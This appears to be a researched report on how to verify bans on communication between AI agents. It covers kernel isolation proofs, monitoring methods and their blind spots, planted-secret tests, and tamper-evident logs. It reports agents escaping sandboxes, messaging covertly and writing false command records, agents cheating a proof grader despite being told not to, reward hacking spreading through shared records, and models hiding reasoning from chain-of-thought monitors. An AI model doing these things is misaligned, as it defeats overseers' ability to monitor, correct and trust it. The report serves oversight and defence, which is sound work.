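Some operating systems come with a mathematical proof of isolation. The proof covers the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls which memory each program can reach and when the program runs. A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions that can affect one another only through deliberately created channels.

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for a kernel of this kind, and a computer checked the proof. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, so it covers every run that the code allows, which no collection of logs could do. It also assumes that the programs inside the partitions are all malicious, work together, and know how the whole system is set up. This is very attractive for AI agents, because nobody would have to understand or trust the model. A partition can hold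 an entire copy of the Linux operating system, so many of an agent's ordinary tools could run in one.

The proof also helps with Lampson's problem of listing the channels. While working on it, Murray and colleagues identified several kernel features that partitions must not share, including some that hadn't been obvious. They found no leak that required a change to the kernel's code, probably because the code had already been through years of scrutiny. An earlier proof that the code meets its specification had taken around 25 person-years.

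The guarantee holds only if the hardware, compiler and boot software work correctly and the partitions are set up properly. The machine must also have a single processor, and attached devices must not read or write memory directly. The proof leaves out timing, so it doesn't cover a program learning something from how long its own work takes. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out such timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can do is reduce their capacity.

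Large AI models don't meet these conditions. They run on many processors at once, and their accelerator chips routinely access memory directly. Developers also tend to serve many agents from the same chips to save money, so one agent's workload can affect how quickly another gets its answer. Even if a developer put each agent's tools in a proven partition, the agents could still have a channel through the machines that run the model.

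Shared services are a bigger problem. If A's partition may send requests to a software store and B's partition may receive files from it, the kernel will correctly allow both. Whether A can reach B then depends on the store, which the kernel's proof does not cover. The developer would have to prove that neither the store nor any other program both agents can use passes information between them, or else give each agent its own copy of each one.

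Agents with internet access can pass information through servers the developer doesn't control. The German wiki where agents left posts, for example, ran on someone else's server, so no proof about OpenAI's own machines could have established what the wiki would show its next visitor.

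## Which monitoring methods exist, and what does each miss?

Nobody can prove that agents are isolated when they run on shared chips and use the internet, so anyone checking a communication ban has to look for breaches. Developers can see the most because they hold the transcripts and run the machines. Many of the monitoring methods are new, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that their limits are "poorly understood".

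Rating a monitor requires both its detection rate, the share of breaches that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that do. Either rate alone can make a poor monitor look good; for example, a monitor that always raises an alarm catches every breach.

### Logs, network records and sensors

A messaging tool can log the sender, recipient, time and text of each message. A gateway, a program that an agent's requests to its tools must pass through, can do the same for many tools at once. The developer usually controls these logs, or the operator does if it runs its own gateway. Any logged message breaches a total ban, but someone has to read the text to tell whether it breaches a partial one. The logs capture nearly everything sent through the tools they cover but miss messages sent any other way, so a single detection rate wouldn't mean much. In July 2026, OpenAI's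 agents sent their 70,000 messages through a software service, so even a perfect log of the official messaging tool would have missed them all.

Network-flow records, held by the developer or its cloud provider, show which machines connected, when, and how much data passed between them, but not what the data contained. A breach might appear as a connection between two sandboxes, or from a sandbox to an address that isn't on the permitted list. But if two agents communicate through a permitted service, each connection looks ordinary. Traffic volume is sometimes a clue, as when the agents' traffic took OpenAI's service offline in early July, but a short message adds almost nothing to the volume.

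An audit of shared storage applies the definition of a channel most directly. The developer lists every place that more than one agent can reach, and records who wrote and who read each item there. Anything that one agent wrote and another read is a potential breach, regardless of its content. The audit misses storage that nobody listed and channels that store nothing, such as delays. It also flags a lot of legitimate sharing. The investigators at OpenAI could narrow their search by the prefix that agents had put on their messages, but an auditor can't count on such a label. A record of reads helps, because a copy of the stored files shows what agents wrote but not whether another agent read it.

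Sensors on the host machine, the computer where an agent's tools run, record which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. Whoever runs the machine controls the sensors. The sensors can show that two agents opened the same file even if neither agent's transcript includes it, which matters because some of the July transcripts contained false records of commands. The sensors don't cover the servers that run the model or machines run by anyone else.

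A sensor is useful only if the agent can't tamper with it. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several American banks have been separating activity records from their agents so that the agents can't alter them. One of the article's sources says institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did there and whether a person approved. These records are sensible to keep, but Reuters' sources give no figures for how often such records reveal a breach. One bank's figure might not apply to another, because the rate depends heavily on whether each bank has found all the channels its agents could use.

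### Software that reads the transcripts

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers have other AI models read it. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's current system. The layer that uses the least compute is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. When the probes flag something, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent goes through the full history, and for sensitive work the system also compares the transcript with network logs. Because the probes may not recognize new kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged traffic.

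Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they check. It samples only 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic in which agents took unauthorized actions during its cybersecurity tests. At this rate, an auditor would expect to read two or three transcripts from a group of 1,200 agents and would almost certainly miss an exchange between two of the agents.

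OpenAI's monitoring has also had gaps in coverage. The company had no misbehavior monitors running on the evaluations where the July incident began. METR and Redwood Research later tested its older monitoring system and found that, between May and July, the system may have failed to review about 10% of the traffic it should have covered from one product, Codex. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

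OpenAI has now tested its claim that the new system would have caught the July agents early. When it replayed the recorded activity, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first left their sandboxes, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In September, the monitors caught a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detection had previously taken weeks. But the monitors still seem much better at noticing escapes than communication between agents, since the replayed alarm could have come more than a day after the agents' first message on the rebuilt board.

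OpenAI ran the replay itself and has not published numerical detection rates, but it says false alarms limit what it can do with the alerts. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Most other alerts wait until working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about its monitors. The claims include that the monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that people have reason to trust them. The first two are claims about coverage and detection rate, and a high rate on half the traffic is not worth much.

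### Published rates, and what they measure

The most careful detection rates so far come from a simulation in Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted. One option was fair, and some agents had secret instructions to push the other. When there were two or more of these colluders, they also had a private channel that the monitor could not see. The experiment had 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without any. Mohsin and Rahman set each monitor to raise false alarms in 1% of the innocent episodes and scored it before the vote.

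| Monitor | Share of attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Two text classifiers | 18% and 20% |
| Two AI models asked to judge the conversation | 10% and 25% |
| Activation probe trained by an earlier published method | 6% |
| Activation probe trained on harder examples | 86% |
| Activation probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

Text monitors did badly partly because there was little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a classifier that knew which side every agent had taken in every round caught only 5%.

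The probes' results are harder to interpret. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced a benchmark, NARCBench, on which probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But every colluder in that benchmark had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused. The earlier method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's own 86% probe could, but mostly because the refusers' prompt contained a note about refusing. When they removed the instructions and private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random refuser, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

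The 45% probe better indicates how well a monitor might detect a decision that nobody ordered. Mohsin and Rahman trained it on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves, so it could not rely on differences between prompts. They ran the main experiment on one fairly small open model, and larger models could give quite different results.

When breaches are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 group conversations and 100 of them involve collusion. At that rate, it would get about 1,000 false alarms. A text classifier that catches 20% of the collusion would add 20 true alarms, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. For the probe that catches 86%, about 8% would be real.

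The definition of a breach used for these monitors is also too narrow for checking a communication ban. The simulation included 600 episodes in which agents used a private channel for honest coordination, and Mohsin and Rahman labeled them innocent. That label suits a study of collusion, but those agents would be violating a ban on communication. A monitor trained on these labels learns to ignore communication that the ban forbids. A different detector, rebuilt from a published design called AcMAS, flagged 76% of the honest coordinators, but it also flagged 19% of agents with no special instructions, which is too many to be practical. None of these figures is a detection rate for forbidden communication as such, and a developer that quotes one in support of a ban should say so.

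### Monitoring the chain of thought

Reasoning models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they act. The developer holds this text and can have another model read it. A breach may be very easy to spot, since an agent may write that it is going to check what the others have found. Many of the agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing.

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring chains of thought but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. A later paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

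More recently, AISI found a case where a monitor missed more violations when it could read the agent's reasoning. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's system card, the document it publishes with a model, does not explain why or state how many records there were. The agent's reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for the actions. Or the monitor may have become less likely to flag anything, in which case its false alarms would have fallen too. A cautious developer could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate an alarm from either, but this would produce more false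 alarms.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. An agent might similarly fail to mention that it got its answer from another agent.

Developers' own measurements suggest that the method is getting weaker. One way to test this is to tell a model to write its reasoning in a certain way and count how often it complies. OpenAI calls this controllability, and prefers it to be low, because a model that can't control its reasoning text will have trouble hiding things in it. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September the picture had changed. Financial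 Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they were monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. The next version's card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that version as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

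Being able to control the text when told to is different from hiding things unprompted, and OpenAI calls controllability an imperfect measure. Still, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It found that some kinds of training increase controllability, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. These findings are easier to believe because they are awkward for OpenAI, which relies on chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard.

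If a monitor flags something during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, because penalizing the text could teach the model to hide its intentions. As a result, training may continue to reward the flagged behavior.

An alarm from the chain of thought is still worth acting on, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence with GPT-6 Astra than it was with GPT-5.5. An outside party that accepts such evidence should ask for new figures for each model.

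### Agents that behave too much alike

Another method is to look for the effects of messages rather than the messages themselves. If agents in the same run make the same choices more often than expected without communication, they may be exchanging information. The developer has the most data for such a test, though a market operator could run one on prices or bids.

It is hard to decide how often agents should agree if they aren't communicating. Suppose agents choose among ten options. Independent random choices would match 10% of the time, but copies of one model tend to choose alike and might match 40% of the time without any contact. Someone who used 10% as the baseline would accuse nearly everyone of communicating. A better baseline is the agreement rate between agents in separate runs, provided those agents had no way to communicate. If that baseline is 40% and 100 pairs from the same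 run match 60% of the time, the gap is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Even then, there may be an innocent explanation, such as agents in the same run having read the same web page. The test also can't distinguish private messages from public signals, such as the posted prices that Anthropic's pricing agents used to collude, and it misses messages that don't change behavior much.

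*Colosseum* (2026) measured how large such effects can be by comparing runs in which agents had a secret channel with runs in which they didn't. With GPT-4.1 mini, the channel raised a score for the coalition's advantage by an average of 2.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). The reported statistics imply about 50 pairs of runs. The interval barely excludes zero, and *Colosseum* treats the result as exploratory. The researchers also knew which runs had the channel, which is what someone checking a ban would need to find out. *Colosseum* does not convert its result into a detection rate for single runs, but the rate would probably be low with an effect this small.

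### What outsiders can record

Outside websites and businesses that agents contact can log each request, and the developer can't edit those logs. The logs can include who posted a message and who later read it. If the message was left on a public site, the site's owner may be the only one with a record of both. But each owner sees only activity on its own site, and may not know that the visitors are agents or that they are forbidden to communicate. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July.

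Agent identifiers could help with this. An identifier is a label that an agent presents when it contacts a service, ideally with a digital signature so that nobody else can use it. The issuer knows which agent has which identifier, and the services keep the logs. Checking a ban between agents requires a separate identifier for each running copy. If a thousand copies share one company-wide label, they look like a single agent, and a message from one copy to another looks like that agent reading its own notes. Identifiers also don't help with agents that don't present them. For example, an agent using an employee's credentials would look like a person, and the banks in Reuters' account are studying how to detect this.

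*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists identity standards among the gaps that still need work. It distinguishes agents under one organization's control, agents from several organizations that share rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can require identifiers on its own systems, and a marketplace can require them of its members, but nobody can impose them on the whole internet. Any detection rate for identifiers would therefore depend mostly on how many agents carry one.

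Anyone can study public traces without permission. The researchers who found the posts on the German wiki only had to read it. But a post signed as an agent's doesn't prove that an agent wrote it, because anyone can sign that way. Counting such traces is also error-prone. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applied statistical tests to a documented incident called the Collusion Wiki, and reports that "every unexplained zero in this paper turned out to be a bug". Before trusting a search that finds no messages, researchers should therefore put a known message in the data and check that the search finds it.

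Users can also keep records of their own sessions. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, built a tool that does this and checks whether an agent follows its privacy policy. Several language models read the policy and vote on how to turn it into formal rules about which data the agent may collect, how it may use them, who may receive them and how long it may keep them. A program on the user's device then looks for sensitive data entering or leaving the agent and checks each transfer against the rules as it happens. Zheng and colleagues found that many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process US social security numbers through outside tools.

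A version of the tool for communication bans seems feasible, since "no other agent may receive this" is a rule about recipients. The tool would need a way to identify which recipients are agents, and it would have to examine every outgoing message, because agents can coordinate without mentioning anything sensitive. It would also work only where the program that controls the agent runs on the user's device, as Zheng and colleagues assume. The user would see what the agent sends to outside services, but not what happens inside those services, and would see nothing from other people's agents. If the developer encrypts the instructions between agents, as OpenAI's Codex does, the record shows only that a message was sent.

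### Planting a secret

Outsiders can also run black-box tests, which require only the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies this approach to agents that work for different parties. The simplest version is to give one agent a secret and check whether another learns it. The example below is illustrative.

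An auditor opens two accounts with an AI service whose developer promises that customers' agents can't communicate. She starts agent A in one account and agent B in the other. Her own software draws a random 20-bit number (0 to 1,048,575), and she gives it to A as the reference number of an order. After both agents have worked for a few hours with their usual tools, she asks B for A's reference number. B may answer only once, and only an exact match counts.

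If no information passed, B's chance of a correct answer is at most

1 / 2²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576,

or about one in a million. It matters that software chose the number. If A had picked it, a copy of the same model might have picked the same one. It also matters how many times she tries. Over 1,000 separate tests with new numbers, the chance of at least one lucky hit rises to about one in a thousand.

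A hit is very strong evidence. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of a working channel at one in a thousand, and expects agents with a channel to pass the number on half the time. After a single hit, a channel is about 500 times more likely than not. A mistake of her own, such as pasting the number into both accounts, is then a more serious worry than luck, so she should check her records and repeat the test with a new number. If B succeeds again, information is getting from A to B, though the service may be at fault rather than the agents, for example if a memory feature mixes up two accounts.

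A miss is much weaker evidence. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a channel exists, again with agents using it half the time. One miss lowers her estimate to 33%. If the tests are independent, ten misses in a row lower it to about 0.1%, which sounds like good evidence that the agents are isolated.

But the tests may well not be independent, and repeating a test does not help if the same thing makes it fail each time. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the model recognizes this kind of test and never uses a channel during one. Then her estimate is 33% after one miss, and it stays at 33% after ten misses or a thousand.

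Models do recognize tests. In an OpenAI study reported by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions from real use of Codex. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it was surprised that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test always makes agents look better than they are, or correct the results by a fixed amount.

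The test can also miss a channel for more ordinary reasons. B may have the number and decline to reveal it. The channel may be slow. At one bit a minute, 20 bits take 20 minutes even without errors, so an auditor who asks after five minutes would be too early. A may also have had no reason to pass on an order number, which the auditor can address by running the test in two ways. Asking both agents to share the number by any permitted means gives her some evidence of whether the system blocks them. She can then give them ordinary work without that request to see whether they communicate on their own. She should also swap A and B, since information may flow in only one direction.

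OpenAI tests its own models for what it calls unauthorized coordination, which it describes as agents carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. An agent could pass that test and still send frequent messages to other agents. The planted-secret test is closer to what a communication ban forbids, and any customer could run it on a public service. But the isolation rule that OpenAI's agents broke covers internal runs, where outsiders can't plant a number unless the company gives them access.

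### Methods by access and channels covered

| Method | Access needed | Channels covered |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging and gateway logs | Developer's or operator's systems | Listed tools only |
| Network-flow records | Developer's or cloud provider's network | Connections between machines, but not the contents |
| Shared-storage audits | Storage contents and access records | Stored items in listed places |
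| Host sensors | The machine that runs the agent's tools | Files, programs and connections on that machine |
| Transcript classifiers | Transcripts | Channels whose use is visible in the text or tool calls |
| Activation probes | The model's internal computations | Potentially any, if the model's internal state reflects its use |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The model's reasoning text | Any channel the agent writes about |
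| Correlation tests | Outputs of many agents, and a clean baseline | Any channel that changes behavior enough to measure |
| Platform and counterparty logs | The service that agents contact | Posts and reads on that service |
| Agent identifiers | An issuer, and services that check them | None alone; they link entries in other logs to agents |
| Public traces | None | Public sites |
| Users' session records | The user's own device or account | Visible traffic to and from that user's agents |
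| Planted-secret tests | Ability to give tasks to both agents | Any channel the agents use during the test |

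## Is a total ban easier to verify than a monitored channel?

If agents behave the same way under both rules, a total ban is easier to verify than a rule that permits one monitored channel. An outsider verifying the ban has to establish that no messages passed between the agents. If one channel is permitted, she has to establish this for every other route and also judge what the agents said on the permitted one.

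But agents with a permitted channel may have less reason to build a hidden one, which would make a search that finds nothing more convincing. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of groups under a total ban build a hidden channel, and that a search finds half of these channels. After a clean search, there is still an 11% chance that a group has one. If a permitted channel cut the 20% to 5%, the same clean search would leave a chance of under 3%.

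### Four rules compared

A developer can also restrict agents to messages in a fixed format, or let them communicate freely and review the record later.

| Rule | What counts as a breach | How ambiguous the evidence is | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Any message between agents | A message is clear evidence of a breach; finding none is weak evidence of compliance | Anything that needs agents to use each other's results |
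| One logged channel | Any message by another route, or forbidden content on the channel | Clear for other routes, often unclear for content | Little |
| Fixed-format messages only | Any message outside the format, or by another route | Clear for the format, unclear if agents hide a code in permitted values | Explanations, and whatever the format's designer did not foresee |
| Free communication, later review | Forbidden content or conduct only | Usually unclear, because a reviewer has to interpret it | None |

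How much a total ban hinders work depends on the task. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, and a ban doesn't hinder that work. It recommends several agents for exploring a large codebase or comparing proposals. Under a ban, a person or an ordinary program can still combine those agents' separate results, but an agent that hits a dead end can't warn the others.

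Reviewing messages later requires no work up front, but it leaves the reviewer with the hardest job. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that divided a cyber campaign among subagents to get past safeguards. Each piece of a divided task can look harmless, so a reviewer who reads messages one at a time may miss the larger task.

### Cheating and whistleblowing among 100 research agents

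A Google DeepMind study published on September 3, 2026 is often read as an argument for permitted channels. Paglieri and five colleagues asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. The library automatically stored every proof the grading program accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would earn zero credit.

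The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one found a flaw in the grader. That agent could redefine the symbols in a problem to turn an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement. Its fake proofs went into a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

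Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof, so the honest agents were running out of problems. Some agents that had refused to cheat then did so. One reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since others had cheated without consequences. Of all the agents, 9% cheated readily and another 5% cheated after first refusing.

A further 24% resisted, using the same channels. One agent audited the library and messaged three others that the proofs were fake. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and posted a warning on the public board. Several complained to the organizers through a feedback tool, but nobody was reading it during the run. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents also had no way to remove fake proofs or penalize the cheaters, and that the same split between cheaters and whistleblowers appeared in other independent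 runs.

The permitted channels left a readable record of the cheating, and some agents found it unprompted. But 62% of the agents never noticed, and nobody who could have stopped the run was watching. The cheating took 27 minutes, so the log was of little use for stopping it unless someone read it within minutes.

In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, Paglieri and colleagues argue that developers should offer channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", because agents without legitimate channels build their own. The study does not appear to have tested this claim. All 100 agents had permitted channels, and neither those three outlets nor Import AI mentions a comparison group without them.

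The OpenAI incident fits the claim. But if OpenAI is right that its agents learned the behavior from training with its collaboration tool, permitted channels can also teach it. A developer could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a permitted channel and counting the messages they send by other routes. OpenAI already lets agents communicate in some of its runs, so it may have much of the data.

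### How a shared record spreads cheating

The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication wouldn't have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. It is mostly right about the audit, because the whistleblowers found the fraud by reading other agents' proofs. Its claim about prevention is doubtful, because although one agent found the flaw alone, most of the others that used it seem to have learned it from the library.

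There is good experimental evidence that cheating spreads this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only cheating would pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record.

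Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A ban that closed the shared record would have stopped cheating from spreading this way.

Monitoring the record helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still displayed them, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. A monitor that only labels bad messages is therefore much weaker than one that can hold a message back until someone has checked it. (Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected cheats would stop the spread.)

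Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. This may be why DeepMind's whistleblowers had so little effect, since every fake proof in the library had already passed the grader.

Isolated agents can still cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. The benefit of a ban also depends on the model, because Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid did not examine whether agents without a shared record look for another way to exchange work, which is the danger that concerns Paglieri and colleagues.

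A developer who bans all communication between agents can still let them report problems to people, which keeps one benefit of open channels. The reports won't reach other agents unless people pass them on. An isolated agent could report a flaw in its own test, but not cheating by agents it can't see. Someone also has to read the reports, and DeepMind's researchers did so only after the run.

### A permitted channel that users can't read

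The case for a monitored channel assumes that whoever checks the rule can read the messages. Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex lost that ability in June 2026, when the company began encrypting the initial task, later messages and follow-up requests that a main agent sends to its subagents. Users could previously read all of these in the records on their own computers. Now only OpenAI can decrypt them, according to *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*.

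OpenAI had not explained the change when The Decoder reported it in July. Some developers suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training models on the messages. The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate data so that its servers don't have to store readable text.

At that point, Codex required encrypted messages between agents for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but used readable messages for GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of a payment company, had asked OpenAI to keep the encryption but save a readable copy for the user. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, a blog post from July 25, 2026, still describes the readable copy as a proposal. OpenAI's more recent API documentation says that messages between agents using the API are encrypted, but gives no reason. It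 doesn't cover Codex, so it is unclear whether Codex users can read the messages now.

The interface shows who sent each message and who received it. A customer could check a total ban on this tool from those records alone, because any message would be a breach. To check a rule about content, she would need the readable copy and would have to trust that it matched what the subagent received.

### Fixed-format messages

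A developer can also make a permitted channel easier to check by limiting what agents can say on it. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental batch feature in Codex that comes close to this. A user supplies a table, Codex assigns one subagent to each row, and each subagent must report exactly one result. The user can require every result to have the same fields.

A program can check the fields without understanding the message, so a breach of the format is unambiguous. But one of the fields in OpenAI's example is a text summary, where an agent could write anything. To restrict communication, a format has to limit the values of the fields as well as their names.

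Suppose each message contains a risk level from 1 to 4, one of ten categories, and a yes or no. This allows 4 × 10 × 2 = 80 different messages, so the contents of one message can carry at most

log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits.

A 200-character summary with 95 possible characters in each position could carry up to 200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits. An agent might also signal through when it sends a message or whether it sends one, so the total information passed between the agents could exceed 6.3 bits.

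A message this short can still give away a test answer, but it is far too short to explain a new exploit, unless agents can send many messages and have agreed on an encoding. The summary field could easily hold such an explanation. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so agents may need to receive only the idea for an exploit.

No published study seems to have measured how much strict formats reduce the useful work agents do. The loss is probably small when one agent hands another a well-defined task. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers. The loss is likely to be larger in research, where the most useful message may be one that nobody planned for. For example, a list of permitted values would have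 excluded the warnings about fake proofs unless the designer had thought to include a value for them.

### Agents from different companies

The comparison changes when different companies control the two agents. A shop's agent might order goods from a supplier's agent through a common protocol such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). A total ban would prevent such orders, and it would be hard to apply because an agent filling in a web form may not know whether a person or another agent will read it.

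A logged channel becomes more attractive when the agents belong to different companies, because each company can keep its own copy of the conversation. If the shop's log has 41 messages and the supplier's has 40, at least one log is wrong. An auditor can find the mismatch without trusting either company, much as the investigators of the OpenAI incident compared the message board with the agents' transcripts. But two competitors whose agents were fixing prices would have good reason to leave the same messages out of their logs. A marketplace that relays the messages could keep a third copy, though it couldn't read messages that the agents had encrypted for each other.

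Besides an agreed message format, the companies or the marketplace need rules for who keeps the messages, how long they keep them, and who may inspect them. They could also agree on a stricter format that lets purchasing agents exchange only product numbers, quantities and prices. This would make it harder to pass on malicious instructions, but no harder to collude on prices.

Later review is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because the reviewer needs records from both and may have legal access to only one. Responsibility is also less clear. A developer can forbid its own agents to contact other agents, but it can't stop another company's agent from writing to them first. An agent that reads such a message has received information, even if it doesn't reply. A ban that applies across companies therefore has to state whether receiving a message is a breach, or only sending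 one.

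## Can outsiders confirm which software runs and that its logs are complete?

Outsiders can sometimes confirm which software a developer's machine has loaded, but they cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. Most ways of monitoring agents rely on records that the developer keeps and could edit. Computer security has well-tested methods for detecting such edits and for identifying software. A proposal from October 2026 would go further by requiring agents to prove, before each action, that it obeys the rules.

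### Chaining log entries together

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, which are short strings that a public formula computes from a file. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a hash chain for the audit log of its permission system for AI agents. The chain below has three entries with invented four-character hashes, though real hashes typically have 64 characters.

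| Entry | Text | The hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A opens its task file | Entry 1 and a fixed starting value | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent A writes to a shared folder | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Agent B reads the shared folder | Entry 3 and b204 | 39fa |

Suppose the developer later edits entry 2 to say that agent A saved private notes. The hash of entry 2 changes, so it no longer matches the b204 that went into entry 3, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. The developer can repair the break by recomputing entry 3 too, which gives a new final hash, say 8b17. Someone seeing the chain for the first time would then find nothing wrong with it. But an outsider who wrote down 39fa earlier will notice the difference. She needs to keep only that one string, however long the log is.

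She also needs to collect the latest hash often. If she asks for it once a day, the developer can rewrite that day's entries until she asks.

Checking a single entry in a long chain is slow, because she has to recompute everything after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the developer hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then computes

h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄), root = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄).

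To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer gives the outsider entry 3, h₄ and h₁₂. She computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root she already holds. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. She never sees the text of the other entries, which helps to protect users' privacy and trade secrets. (The developer should add random characters to short, predictable entries before hashing them, or she could guess the text and check her guess.)

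The tree also lets her check that entries have only been added to the log. If four more entries arrive, the new root is the hash of the old root and h₅₆₇₈, the combined hash of the new entries. Given h₅₆₇₈, she can hash the root she already holds with it and check that the result matches the new root. These proofs stay small even for huge logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

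### Comparing copies

A developer could still keep two logs. Suppose a customer knows that her agent received a message at 10:14. The developer shows her a log that includes the message but shows a regulator one that omits it. Each log passes every check described above. The customer and the regulator can discover the difference only by comparing the logs' roots. If the developer signed both roots, they can also prove to anyone else that it kept two logs.

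Certificate Transparency is a working example of logs that outsiders can compare. Browsers use a website's certificate to check its identity, so a false certificate could help a criminal impersonate a bank. According to *Right to History*, Certificate Transparency records every certificate in a public Merkle-tree log and now protects billions of them. A bank can search these logs for certificates it never requested.

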